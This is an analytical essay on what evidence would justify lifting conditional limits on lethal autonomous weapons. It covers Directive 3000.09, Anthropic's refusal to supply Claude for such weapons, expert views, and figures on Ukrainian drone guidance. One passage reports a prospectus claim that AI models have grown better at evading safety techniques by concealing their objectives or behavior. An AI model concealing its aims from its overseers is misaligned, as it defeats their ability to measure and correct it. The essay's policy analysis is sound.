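# What evidence would justify lifting a conditional restriction on lethal AI autonomy

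## What a conditional restriction on lethal autonomy is

An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Some have been in service for decades, mainly to shoot down incoming missiles or attack radars. Newer drones with onboard image recognition could attack a wider range of targets, including people, and some governments, campaign groups and AI companies now want limits on such weapons.

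Some opponents of lethal autonomy want it banned permanently. They hold that a machine should not decide to kill a person, however accurately it does so, and no test result would answer that objection. Others oppose it for now because today's systems make too many mistakes, and would allow it once that changed. This second position is a conditional restriction, and it implies an exit criterion, which is the evidence or event that would end the restriction. Those who hold this position need to state the criterion. Otherwise there is no way to tell whether the condition has been met, and the restriction can become a permanent ban or lapse under pressure without evidence to justify either outcome.

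In practice, conditional and unconditional positions mix. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) counts about 30 countries and 165 nongovernmental organizations that have called for a preemptive ban, with concerns that include operational risk and accountability. Perfect accuracy would remove the objection about operational risk but might not remove the one about accountability. A government that backs a ban only because the weapons make mistakes therefore holds a conditional view, whatever the wording of the treaty it supports. The United States has no ban of either kind, though senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before the military may develop or field them.

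### The five parts of an exit criterion

Suppose a government has a drone that hunts armored vehicles, and has promised that an operator will approve every attack until the drone is reliable enough to attack without approval. That condition is not yet specific enough for evidence to satisfy, so the government would first have to settle five things.

1. The measure, meaning what the testers count. It could be the share of attacks that hit something other than a lawful target, or the share of civilian trucks that the drone labels as armored vehicles. A drone can score well on one of these and badly on the other.
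2. The threshold, meaning how good a score is good enough. This can be a fixed number or a comparison with a human baseline, the measured error rate of people doing the same task under the same conditions.
3. The test conditions: terrain, weather, jamming, decoys, how many civilians are about.
4. The judge, meaning who examines the results and declares the condition met, and whether that body also built the weapon or wants to use it.
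5. What would bring the restriction back, such as a software update, a move to a different theater of war, or a run of bad strikes.

Public policy documents tend to specify some of these and leave others unspecified. The US policy on such weapons is Directive 3000.09, last reissued as the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires realistic testing that includes adversaries who adapt, and an approved weapon needs new approval if its algorithm, target set or environment changes substantially. But the public text gives no numerical threshold. It makes an under secretary responsible for overseeing "the establishment of minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", and it explains minimizing failure as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels". Human Rights Watch (2023) found a similar gap in the requirement that commanders and operators exercise "appropriate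 levels of human judgment", because the directive doesn't specify what level is appropriate or who decides.

A weapon could also pass every reliability test its makers set and still provide no evidence of robustness. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) defines reliability as performing as required "under given conditions", and robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including unintended ones. The memorandum, issued in June 2026, ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and yearly reviews after that, but no revised edition appears to have come out by early December.

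### Who selects the target

The Department of Defense classifies these weapons by the operator's role. Once activated, an autonomous weapon system "can select and engage targets" without further input from its operator. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon designed so that a person can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon system attacks only "individual targets or specific target groups that have been selected by an operator". The Congressional Research Service matches these three categories, in order, to a human "out of", "on" and "in" the loop, phrases that journalists and academics often use.

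Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends on whether it selects its own targets. A semi-autonomous weapon may find, identify and track possible targets, rank the ones an operator has chosen, time the shot and guide itself to the target. The definitions do not depend on how sophisticated the software is. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a 2022 commentary by Gregory Allen for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, points out that they do not mention machine learning. US policy does not require a human in the loop, and Allen wrote the commentary partly to correct senior officers who believed it did. The belief has lasted. In June 2026, NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quoted a Defense Department official as saying that under the directive an operator "has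 always been in the loop".

The categories are unclear in two places. One is the term "specific target group", which covers a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a model of tank. The July 2026 Just Security article *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of a commander who sends a drone swarm against a formation seen 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. If the swarm then searches the area for individual tanks that presumably belonged to the formation, it is not clear that a person still selected them.

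A second ambiguity is that the definitions of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons overlap. A weapon is autonomous if it *can* select and engage targets alone, and semi-autonomous if its users *intend* it to engage only targets an operator has selected. A drone that can select and engage targets alone therefore fits both definitions if its crew is under orders not to use that ability.

Existing weapons vary in their degree of autonomy. The Israeli Harpy, in service since the early 1990s, circles over an area for up to nine hours, waits for a signal that matches its stored library of enemy radars, and dives on the source. It is autonomous by the US definition because no person approves the attack, even though it is an old, simple weapon that needs no machine learning. Earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600, a drone that carries its own warhead, were semi-autonomous. They could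 pursue a target after losing the radio link, but an operator had picked that target and flown the drone until the final dive.

Anduril's Altius 600 and 700 drones are harder to classify. According to Just Security, they can recognize and track targets and hunt in coordinated groups, and Anduril has marketed them as having an operator "on the loop", but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still approve each attack. This restriction consists of design choices and a procedure, and lifting it might take little more than a software change and a new order.

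For two other weapons, the dispute is over what happened in the field. A UN panel listed the Turkish Kargu-2 among weapons that hunted retreating fighters in Libya with "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability" (reprinted in the ICRC's legal casebook under *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*). Its maker, STM, disputes that the drone acted autonomously, and the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) notes that the panel did not say for certain that such weapons killed anyone.

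Russia's V2U, a strike drone in use against Ukraine since 2025, can "autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence", according to a Ukrainian intelligence statement quoted in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025). UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, says operators can also fly it by hand. Outside analysts have not settled how autonomous it is. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, from mid-2026, describes the V2U as fully autonomous but says in the same passage that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy aboard a drone. The hardware can show what the V2U is able to do, but not how often Russian crews let it choose targets. Without knowing that, nobody can treat its combat record as evidence about autonomous targeting.

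### The steps of an attack

US doctrine divides an attack into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Different restrictions apply to different steps, and two people who both favor "keeping a human in control" can have different ones in mind.

| Step | What happens | Restrictions that reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Sensors or records turn up a possible target | Limits on AI in targeting software |
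| Fix | Analysts or software identify it and pin down its location | Limits on AI in targeting software |
| Track | Sensors follow it | Limits on AI in targeting software |
| Target | Someone or something decides to attack it, and with what | Limits on autonomous weapons; rules requiring human approval; limits on AI in targeting software |
| Engage | The weapon homes in and strikes | Limits on autonomous weapons, where no operator selected the target; rules requiring a supervisor who can abort |
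| Assess | Analysts or software check what the weapon hit | Usually none |

A restriction on autonomous weapons thus allows machines to perform most of the sequence, and militaries have automated much of it. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that AI in Ukraine handles separate jobs, such as recognizing targets in drone footage or steering the last stretch of a flight, and typically does not carry out a whole attack, from finding a target to striking it. The assessment step gets little attention from either side, although any count of wrongful engagements (attacks on people or objects that are not lawful targets, including one's own forces) depends on it. If the software that chose the target also assesses the strike, its mistakes can go unrecorded.

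Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, who wrote CSIS's mid-2026 analysis, want the US definition to cover the software that assigns targets to whole fleets of drones, since the decision to strike is increasingly made there rather than in the munition. That would close a real gap, but it would still leave out software that only recommends targets, even if it recommends many and a person looks at each only briefly, because a person does intervene. Congress has considered going further with a defense bill, approved by the Senate Armed Services Committee in June 2026, that by NOTUS's account would forbid planning attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", which the text does not define. The same bill urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, according to Liang (2026) in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

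### Which kind of AI

"AI" in this debate covers at least two technologies that need very different tests. One is purpose-built image recognition, which uses a program trained to find objects such as tanks and artillery in camera images and small enough to run on a computer inside a drone. It gives a score and a label from a short fixed list. Testers can show it thousands of images whose contents they know and count its mistakes.

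The other is the frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as Anthropic's Claude or the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT. These models can process documents, intercepted messages and images together and answer in open-ended text. NOTUS reports that they help American troops identify likely targets, and that Claude reportedly helped to orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran. A developer or an army could also put such a model inside a weapon and let it choose targets. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude in fully autonomous weapons, citing reliability.

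Evidence about one technology is a poor guide to the other. A low error rate on pictures of tanks is no reason to trust a model's reading of a file on a building, and a model that summarizes intelligence well may be poor at telling a tank from a tractor through smoke. Early in the same war, the United States struck a girls' school that its records listed as a military facility. NOTUS attributes the strike to reportedly outdated data and does not say that a model chose the target. But the case shows that bad records can cause such a strike even if the image recognition aboard the missile is flawless, because it would still guide the missile to the listed building.

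### What the law requires, and how errors count

Three rules of the law of armed conflict apply to every attack, whether a person or a machine carries it out, so any test of an autonomous weapon needs to account for them. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at fighters and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker should expect civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. Precautions require an attacker to do what is feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, and to call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

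Distinction seems the easiest to test, though it requires more than identifying objects. A surrendering soldier is no longer a lawful target but may look much as he did a minute earlier. Proportionality can't be scored from an image alone, because it depends on what the commander hopes to gain. It also depends on the expected harm to civilians, which sensors can miss. The Harpy can correctly recognize a radar by its signal, but the signal does not show that the radar is on the roof of an apartment block. Testing precautions requires watching a system over time to see, for example, whether it breaks off an attack on a tank when a bus pulls up beside it.

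Testers can count two kinds of error. A false positive is a non-target that the system labels as a target, such as a farm truck taken for a missile launcher. A false negative is a real target that the system misses. Making the system more cautious reduces false positives but usually adds false negatives, so it is easy to improve either figure alone. A weapon that never fires makes no wrongful engagements, but the Department of Defense expressly says that this is not what minimizing failure means. Misses also matter to soldiers because a launcher that a drone overlooks may fire on them.

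The harm done by a given false positive rate depends on the base rate, which is the share of people or objects in view that are lawful targets. A drone may mistake civilian vehicles for targets at the same low rate over a desert road where an armored column is moving as over a city where nearly every vehicle is civilian. But the city has far more civilian vehicles to misidentify and very few real targets, so most of what the drone selects for attack there could be civilian.

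## The view that AI is not yet reliable enough

The main public text for the "not yet" position is about a page long and comes from an AI company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, explained on February 26 why the company would not let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, despite a threat to blacklist it. (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.)

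Amodei calls partially autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine "vital to the defense of democracy" and says that fully autonomous ones "may prove critical for our national defense". But he argues that today's frontier AI systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", and that supplying them for this purpose would put American troops and civilians at risk. He also writes that, without proper oversight, such weapons cannot match the critical judgment of professional troops, and that they need "proper guardrails, which don't exist today".

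The restriction covers only weapons that, in Amodei's words, "take humans out of the loop entirely". That may leave out operator-supervised weapons, although the Pentagon counts them as autonomous. His claim is also about frontier models, so it does not apply to the Harpy or to the small image-recognition programs aboard many drones.

### Reliability and guardrails

Even perfect accuracy in choosing targets would not end the restriction, because the second condition also requires guardrails. Amodei does not say what these are. They could be technical, such as a working abort command or a hard limit on where the weapon may fire, and testers could check those.

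But he has also described a worry that testing could not resolve. In remarks broadcast a few days later by WBUR (2026), a Boston public radio station, he spoke of "a large army of drones or robots" with no human soldiers to decide whom to shoot, and called for a conversation about who oversees it. Presumably he was thinking in part of soldiers' ability to refuse unlawful orders. Who should command such a force is a question for legislatures and courts, so part of the oversight condition may call for new laws or institutions rather than evidence about machines.

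The reliability condition is also ambiguous, because it could refer to accuracy, predictability or both. In the same remarks, Amodei said that AI models have a "basic unpredictability" that developers have not solved. Suppose one drone mistakes 5% of civilian trucks for military ones, but only when the sun is low, while another mistakes 1% of them with no discernible pattern. A commander could avoid nearly all of the first drone's errors by grounding it at dawn and dusk. The second has the lower error rate, but restricting when it flies would not help. If the main concern is unpredictability, a low average error rate would only partly address it.

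### What the statement leaves out

Measured against the five parts of an exit criterion, the statement is mostly blank.

Amodei mentions danger to "America's warfighters and civilians", which suggests that the measure of reliability should count attacks on one's own side as well as on civilians. His phrase could mean all civilians or only American ones, though the people most exposed to a mistaken strike are those who live where the war is.

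He gives no threshold for lifting the restriction. His comparison with "highly trained, professional troops" suggests a human baseline, but he applies it to judgment, which is harder to score than accuracy. He doesn't say whether a machine should match the troops or outperform them, nor does he specify test conditions or what would justify reinstating the restriction.

Amodei does not say who should judge whether AI has become reliable enough, and this may be the most serious gap. Anthropic is the judge by default, because it decides what it sells. Yet he also writes that the Department of War, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and whether a weapon is reliable enough to use in battle looks very much like a military decision. He could answer that the company is only judging its own product, as any manufacturer may, but then its judgment and the military's would have to be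 made separately, and they could conflict.

### What Anthropic has added since

Anthropic does not appear to have filled these gaps by early December 2026. Its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, which followed the decision to blacklist the company, described the weapons and surveillance limits as "two narrow exceptions" to its support for lawful national security uses. In a passage quoted in TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic challenges Pentagon fines* (2026), Amodei justified the weapons limit only on the grounds that today's models are not reliable enough and that using them this way would endanger troops and civilians. This version no longer mentions guardrails. If Anthropic followed this shorter wording, better accuracy might be enough to justify lifting the limit after all.

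In October, Anthropic revised its rules for how customers may use Claude. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced new controls for cases in which Claude takes physical actions autonomously. In the revised *Usage Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises to update the policy "as our technology and the associated risks evolve". That wording would allow the rules to be tightened or loosened, but it doesn't specify what would trigger a change.

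According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Anthropic's share prospectus, public since October 26, treats the dispute as a business risk. As described there, it gives no criterion for lifting the restriction, though investors would want to know when a closed market could open. The company warns of "significant reputational harm" however its court case over the blacklisting ends, and of customers who may delay buying or stay away. It also tells investors that advanced AI poses existential risks, particularly if people misuse or weaponize it or let it operate with high autonomy. The February statement does not give this reason for caution about autonomous weapons, and a good score at identifying targets would not remove it.

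Nolan also reports a passage in the prospectus saying that Anthropic's models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives or behavior, and that the company's ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". Alignment here means whether a model pursues the aims its developers intend, which is separate from whether it can tell a tank from a truck. The passage bears on whether anyone could write a criterion at all, because every targeting test assumes that a model will behave in the field as it did under test. If that assumption weakens, a later model could be more accurate than today's but harder to certify. Iain Overton (2026), in *Anthropic’s prospectus*, written for the charity Action on Armed Violence, likewise takes the filing as evidence that safeguards and human oversight have limits that matter in war.

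### The offer of joint research

The February statement comes closest to describing how the restriction could be lifted when Amodei says that Anthropic offered to work directly with the Department of War on research to make these systems more reliable. He says the department did not accept.

Such a project could have supplied some of what the statement lacks. The two sides would have had to agree on what to count in order to know whether a model was improving. The military could have contributed things an AI company is unlikely to have, such as weapons ranges and recordings from real operations. After a few years of shared results, the two sides might have been able to agree on a threshold.

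Amodei's offer covers reliability, but he describes no similar plan for the guardrails and doesn't say who would have decided that the research had succeeded. The offer does show that he means the condition literally, since a company that opposed these weapons on principle would be unlikely to volunteer to help make them work.

### Why the surveillance limit is different

Anthropic's other limit, on mass domestic surveillance, rests on an unconditional objection. Amodei calls such surveillance "incompatible with democratic values" and says that, where it is legal, the only reason is that the law has not caught up with AI. In the passage TechCentral.ie quotes, he calls it a violation of fundamental rights. He never suggests that the models are too inaccurate for it.

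Progress in AI therefore strengthens Amodei's case against surveillance while weakening his case against autonomous weapons. The US government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Amodei fears that powerful AI could assemble those scattered records into a picture of anyone's life, and a more reliable model would do this better. Press coverage and supporters usually mention the two "red lines" together, which makes it easy to assume that they are equally firm.

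### The case for a "not yet" rule

A conditional restriction depends on evidence about what machines can do, which can change quickly. According to Live Science's *Anthropic collides with the Pentagon over AI safety*, Anthropic's models could barely operate a web browser in late 2024, but by February 2026 the company said that one of them could fill out online forms as well as a person. Filling out forms is very different from identifying targets. Still, if a permanent rule had been based on what models could not do in 2024, some of the reasons for it would already be out of date.

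A conditional restriction can also win support from people who disagree about ethics. In the Future of Life Institute's *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War’s ultimatum* (2026), the physicist Max Tegmark, who founded the institute, called fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance "affronts to our dignity and liberty". He praised Anthropic for defending the principle that AI should *never* kill people without meaningful human control, but Amodei's statement contains no such principle. The two men want the same thing done in 2026, which may be enough agreement for a rule that has to hold now, though they would probably disagree once a system passed the tests.

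The third advantage of a conditional rule is that it gives developers a reason to improve. Under a permanent ban, a company gains nothing in this market by making its targeting more reliable, and under unrestricted permission it can sell what it already has. A conditional rule rewards the company that meets the condition. This works only if developers know the condition and buyers can't easily switch suppliers. TechCentral.ie reports that within days of the dispute, OpenAI announced an agreement to replace Anthropic in the Pentagon's classified systems. Whatever limits that agreement contained, it made Anthropic's refusal less of a setback for the Pentagon than it might have been.

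### Support from a general and an engineer

Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, so he is hard to dismiss as hostile to military AI. Gary Marcus's *Retired US Air Force General Jack Shanahan on the Anthropic-Pentagon tensions* reprints a comment in which Shanahan ruled out using any large language model, the technology behind Claude and ChatGPT, "in its current form" in fully autonomous lethal weapons, and said "It's ludicrous even to suggest it." The phrase "in its current form" makes his view conditional, like Amodei's, and he offers no test either. He also wanted something broader than one company's contract terms. Briefly's *Here's what smart people are saying about Anthropic's public spat* quotes him calling for government, industry and universities to work out governance for "all frontier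 models, from all companies".

Missy Cummings, a former Navy combat pilot and now an engineering professor at George Mason University, welcomed Anthropic's position but, according to TechCentral.ie, criticized the AI industry for overselling its products. She had already gone further than either man in saying when a restriction could end. In *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, a paper for a 2025 machine-learning conference, she called for a moratorium until researchers can predict "hallucinations", cases in which a model makes up all or part of its answer.

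Her argument starts from four levels of reasoning. The lowest is skill, such as keeping a drone stable in flight, and the second is rules, such as staying inside an assigned area. The third is knowledge, which an operator needs when no rule fits the situation, and the highest is expertise, for cases where much of what matters is unknown. Drones already do well at skill and rules, but decisions to attack often require knowledge or expertise. In the 1991 Gulf War, the United States bombed an Iraqi plant whose English sign identified it as a maker of baby milk. American officials called the sign a ruse and the plant a biological weapons facility, and people still argue about who was right. To decide correctly, a commander would have had to consider what the plant used to make, whether anyone had converted it, and why the sign was in English.

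Some developers hope that generative AI can supply this kind of judgment. Cummings replies that a model that sometimes invents answers adds uncertainty where there is already too much. She cites hallucination rates of 28.6% for GPT-4 in scientific writing and 58% in legal analysis, but these figures are dated because developers have replaced those models several times since. Her criterion does not depend on the rates. She thinks that nobody can eliminate hallucinations, and asks instead for models of when they are likely and how large the error will be, so that engineers can work around them. Amodei called the same problem unpredictability. To address it, Cummings proposes a national research effort on hallucinations, a new science of testing and certification, and physical test ranges where systems can encounter rare situations under controlled conditions.

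Cummings covers more of the five parts than Anthropic does. She names something to measure and describes where to test it, but she sets no threshold for how good the predictions must be and names no certifying body.

She also addresses the problem that AI systems mature through use in the real world, so a ban on battlefield use could keep the technology too immature for the ban ever to end. Nobody knew how often self-driving cars brake for objects that aren't there, for example, until the cars were on public roads. Her solution is the test ranges. They would be expensive and might not reproduce war closely enough, but without something like them her moratorium could unintentionally become permanent.

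Cummings disagrees with Anthropic about which uses to restrict. She would keep generative AI out of weapon control even with a human supervisor, because people under time pressure tend to accept what a machine recommends. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, makes the related complaint that arguing over companies' red lines distracts from the inaccuracy of the technology, which militaries are also adopting for software that recommends targets. Peter Asaro, a co-founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, gave Live Science the example of Lavender and Gospel, Israeli systems that reportedly use AI to generate long target lists for a person to approve.

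Anthropic can reply that a less reliable model is tolerable for recommending targets because a human reviewer catches some of its errors. That is reasonable if the reviewer has the time and information to disagree. If not, unreliability is nearly as strong an argument against using AI to recommend targets as it is against autonomous weapons, and it does not fully justify the line Anthropic draws between them.

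### A promise to build them later

Opponents of lethal autonomy can read Amodei's statement as a promise, because he says these weapons may prove critical, names unreliability as the main obstacle, and offers to help fix it. On this reading, his company objects to autonomous killing only while it is unreliable.

The statement does not strictly commit Anthropic to selling AI for autonomous weapons later, and the company could find new objections. It would have trouble defending them, however, after telling the public that the obstacles were reliability and guardrails. A better defense of the position is that it is honest. Someone who believes that a sufficiently accurate and well-supervised weapon would be acceptable should say so rather than borrow a moral objection they do not hold. This will not satisfy people who think machines should never decide to kill. It confirms their suspicion that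 Anthropic does not share that principle, but it also shows them where they and Anthropic disagree.

### A condition that anyone can declare met

The other objection is that Anthropic would control the standard. If nobody has defined "reliable enough", the company could announce that its models had reached it, perhaps when it needed the revenue, and no outsider could show that it was wrong. Critics can point out that Anthropic loosened its core safety policy two days before Amodei's statement. Citing competition, it replaced self-imposed limits on model development with a nonbinding framework, according to a CNN report excerpted in *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* (Currier, 2026). Tegmark argued in the Future of Life Institute statement that basic rights should not be "at the mercy of a company's internal policy", so lawmakers should write the limits into law. A law that said only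 "reliable enough" would have the same defect, because a government agency could then declare the standard met and no outsider could show that it was wrong.

In Anthropic's defense, it kept the weapons limit when giving it up would have been easier and more profitable. This is good evidence that it meant what it said in February, but weaker evidence about what it will do when its own engineers think the models are ready. There are also reasons not to set a numerical threshold too early. Cummings notes that researchers do not agree on how to define or measure hallucinations, and a company that set a threshold now might choose one that is easy to pass and a poor measure of safety. That could excuse the lack of a threshold for some time, but it is a poorer excuse for not proposing an outside body to judge the evidence, since Anthropic could have done so without knowing what the evidence would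 be.

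## The view that military review and existing law are enough

Under Anthropic's restriction, a supplier judges whether AI is reliable enough for war. The Pentagon holds that this judgment belongs to the government, which already has a procedure for making it. Elected leaders and the commanders under them choose among lawful weapons, the law of armed conflict governs each attack, and senior officials review many autonomous weapons before the military develops or fields them. If that system works, a company's added restriction makes nobody safer and takes a military decision away from people the public can hold responsible.

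### Who should decide

Voters can remove a president, Congress can question a general and cut a program's funding, and a court-martial can try an officer for an unlawful attack. None of them oversees a company's usage policy, which its executives can rewrite whenever they like. The supplier also knows too little about the operation to compare a drone strike with the artillery barrage a commander might order instead, or to judge what would happen to nearby troops if nobody attacked.

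National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which President Trump signed on June 5, 2026, sets out the government's case. It refers to "an unbroken chain of command and accountability" from the democratic process through civilian and military leaders to the troops. A Defense Department statement to NOTUS likewise assigned responsibility to the operator and the chain of command, not the software.

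The memorandum applies this principle to purchasing. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, with exceptions lasting at most a year. Soldiers have an obvious interest in these rules, since a drone that its maker can switch off remotely could fail them in battle. In their 2026 analysis for CSIS, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande go further, arguing that a private company can no more hold the software for directing whole fleets of drones than it could hold the nuclear arsenal.

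This is a good argument about who should decide, but it doesn't establish what they need to know. A government with every right to choose a weapon can still choose one that misidentifies tractors as tanks. The law requires an attacker to do what is feasible to verify a target, but it sets no maximum error rate for a machine that does the verifying.

Accountability cannot replace test results either. If a drone picks the wrong truck, its commander decided only where and when to release it. Whether that decision was reasonable depends on how reliable the commander had reason to think the drone was, so an investigator would want to see the tests. The purchasing rule also has a drawback. The supplier may be the first to discover a fault in its model, and under the rule it could warn the military but could not itself stop the model.

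### Jamming, speed and rivals

A rule that a person must approve every attack works only while the weapon can communicate with that person, and in Ukraine it often can't. Bondar's March 2025 study for CSIS describes portable Russian jammers that protect valuable equipment within about 200 to 300 meters, so a remotely piloted drone tends to lose its signal on the final approach. Hills and buildings also block radio. Even a working signal can lag by two to three seconds, and in that time a truck at 60 kilometers an hour travels 33 to 50 meters. A former official from the Pentagon office that rewrote Directive 3000.09 argued in War on the Rocks that jamming in Ukraine had shown why militaries need AI-enabled weapons.

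Human control also requires more personnel. Bondar and Mande estimate that a single strike by a small drone takes a crew of three to six, including the pilot, the engineer who prepares the explosive and the commander who approves the attack. In a large raid, defenders may not have time for a person to approve each interception. In October 2025, Russia launched about 5,300 Shahed-type attack drones and 222 missiles at Ukrainian cities.

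The strength of the jamming argument depends on when the link fails. If the operator sees the target before then, the weapon only has to steer itself the rest of the way, and US policy already treats that as semi-autonomous. The argument for letting the weapon choose the target applies only where no operator can see it before the link fails, for instance far behind the enemy's jammers.

The argument about rivals is harder to weigh. Memorandum 11 accuses competitors of using military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". Bondar and Mande warn that Russia learns from every engagement of its V2U drone and that the United States cannot keep up by deliberating. But outsiders don't know how often the V2U chooses its own targets. An enemy's willingness to use an unreliable weapon can only be a reason to tolerate more errors, not evidence that the weapon is reliable, and a government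 that accepts this reason should be able to say how many more errors it would tolerate. Bondar and Mande's remedy is fairly cautious, and someone who favors a conditional restriction could agree to all of it. They want the military to start experimenting now in its training areas, where it controls the conditions, and to expand autonomy as it learns where the systems fail.

### What the Ukrainian hit rates measure

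Bondar's 2025 study contains the figures that best support the military case. Small drones flown by hand reached their targets about 10 to 20% of the time, compared with about 70 to 80% for drones that guided themselves on the final approach.

The pilot flies such a drone toward the enemy, finds a target on the video feed and locks on. An onboard computer then flies the last 100 to 1,000 meters, according to Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* (2025), which interviewed Bondar. The pilot can lock on from outside a small jammer's range, so losing the signal afterward matters much less. One company's add-on module, with a camera and a small computer, costs about $50 to $100.

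Bondar says the software multiplies the success rate by three to four, which is right only for the upper end of the manual range. Going from 20% to between 70 and 80% is a gain of 3.5 to 4 times, but starting from 10% the gain is seven- to eightfold. Her other summary, that one or two drones now do the work of eight or nine, fits a manual rate of 11 or 12%. Frontline operators told CSIS that most missions with small, cheap drones succeed 10 to 15% of the time, while highly skilled operators manage 30 to 50%. Compared with those skilled operators, the software improves success by only 1.4 to 2.7 times, so it is partly making up for poor training and exhaustion.

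The study drew on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with drone manufacturers from both countries. The stated basis for its figures is that several interviewees from different military organizations and companies agreed on them. The interviewees should know, but some of them sell the guidance systems, and their agreement can't replace a count of launches and hits, which would show how uncertain the figures are and whether the guided drones faced the same jamming, weather and types of target as the others. "Success" is also defined fairly loosely, since the operators expect a hit within a "reasonable radius", which probably means hitting the tank but not necessarily its weak point.

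Breaking Defense reports that 10,000 of the nearly 2 million drones Ukraine bought in 2024 are known to have had this guidance, or about half of one percent, though Bondar cautioned that the real number might be much higher. She estimated that the military wanted guidance on half of its 2025 purchases. If guidance makes a drone three or four times as likely to hit, equipping half the fleet would produce 2 to 2.5 times as many hits, well short of the article's "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power". A twelve-fold increase would also require about five or six times as many drones.

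Even with these corrections, the benefit is probably large. Civilians may benefit too, because a drone that loses its signal carries its explosive somewhere other than the target. The figures can't show whether a machine should choose targets, because a person had already chosen them in these missions. Bondar told Breaking Defense that "we're very far from killer robots." A drone that flew perfectly into a farm truck its pilot had mistaken for a missile launcher would presumably count as a success. The study therefore supports automating the last part of the flight, which most restrictions on autonomous weapons already allow, but it gives no false positive rate for choosing targets.

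### Directive 3000.09 as a conditional restriction

The United States has had a conditional restriction since November 2012. Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to verify a list of conditions and then approve certain weapons before they can be used, but it forbids no type of weapon. Lawfare has pointed out that people inside and outside the Pentagon have often mistaken this for a ban. The former official in War on the Rocks recalls that advocacy groups suspected a secret stockpile of killer robots, while many in the department believed such weapons were prohibited.

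The 2023 edition was partly meant to clear this up. It runs to 24 pages, up from 15, adds a flowchart, and sets up a working group to advise on which weapons need review. Experts told Breaking Defense that it added no major limits. Michael Horowitz, whose office led the rewrite, told reporters it was "not a major policy change" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

#### Which weapons need senior review

For example, a drone that hunts armored vehicles is semi-autonomous and exempt from senior review if an operator selects every target and the military does not intend the drone to work any other way. If it also has a mode in which it searches an area and attacks what it finds, it needs review, even if crews seldom plan to use that mode. Adding the mode later through a software update would also require review, because it would count as modifying a non-autonomous weapon. The Department of Defense forbids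 its commanders to modify or use a weapon in a way that falls outside the exemptions without senior approval, so a crew could not lawfully switch on such a mode on its commander's order alone.

The other three exemptions do cover autonomous weapons. Two are for operator-supervised weapons that fire at equipment in defense. One of these covers the defense of bases and crewed ships and vehicles against attacks too sudden or too numerous for a person to handle one by one, and the other covers the defense of uncrewed vehicles and vessels. The third exemption is for non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, which could include jamming a radio. No exemption covers an autonomous weapon that selects people as targets.

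Exempt weapons still need testing and a legal review. Before development and again before fielding, the department must also record why a weapon is exempt. The directive does not apply at all to mines, cyber capabilities or any system that is not itself a weapon.

#### The two reviews

A weapon that needs senior review must pass it twice, once before formal development and again before fielding. In most programs, formal development begins only after a preliminary design review, so engineers can build and try out early prototypes without senior review. The definition of fielding excludes tests, exercises and experiments.

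| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Human judgment | The design allows "appropriate levels" of it | Demonstrations show that the weapon, training and doctrine allow it |
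| Time and area of attack | The weapon will stay within intended limits, or else stop or ask an operator | No separate item |
| Risk to non-targets | The design and plan of use account for it | No separate item |
| Testing | Plans exist to establish reliability in realistic conditions, including enemy action | Tests assess reliability in those conditions and have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
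| Failures | The design minimizes their likelihood and consequences | Safeguards are in place, with monitoring for changes in environment, data and use |
| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

For the armored-vehicle drone, the first review would examine how the drone would tell a tank from a bus, how long it may search, and whether the test plan includes decoys and jamming. The second would examine the results of those tests. The testing must be realistic and must look for behavior that nobody anticipated. After the first round of operational tests, the military keeps collecting data, and it must test later changes to make sure they haven't weakened critical safety features.

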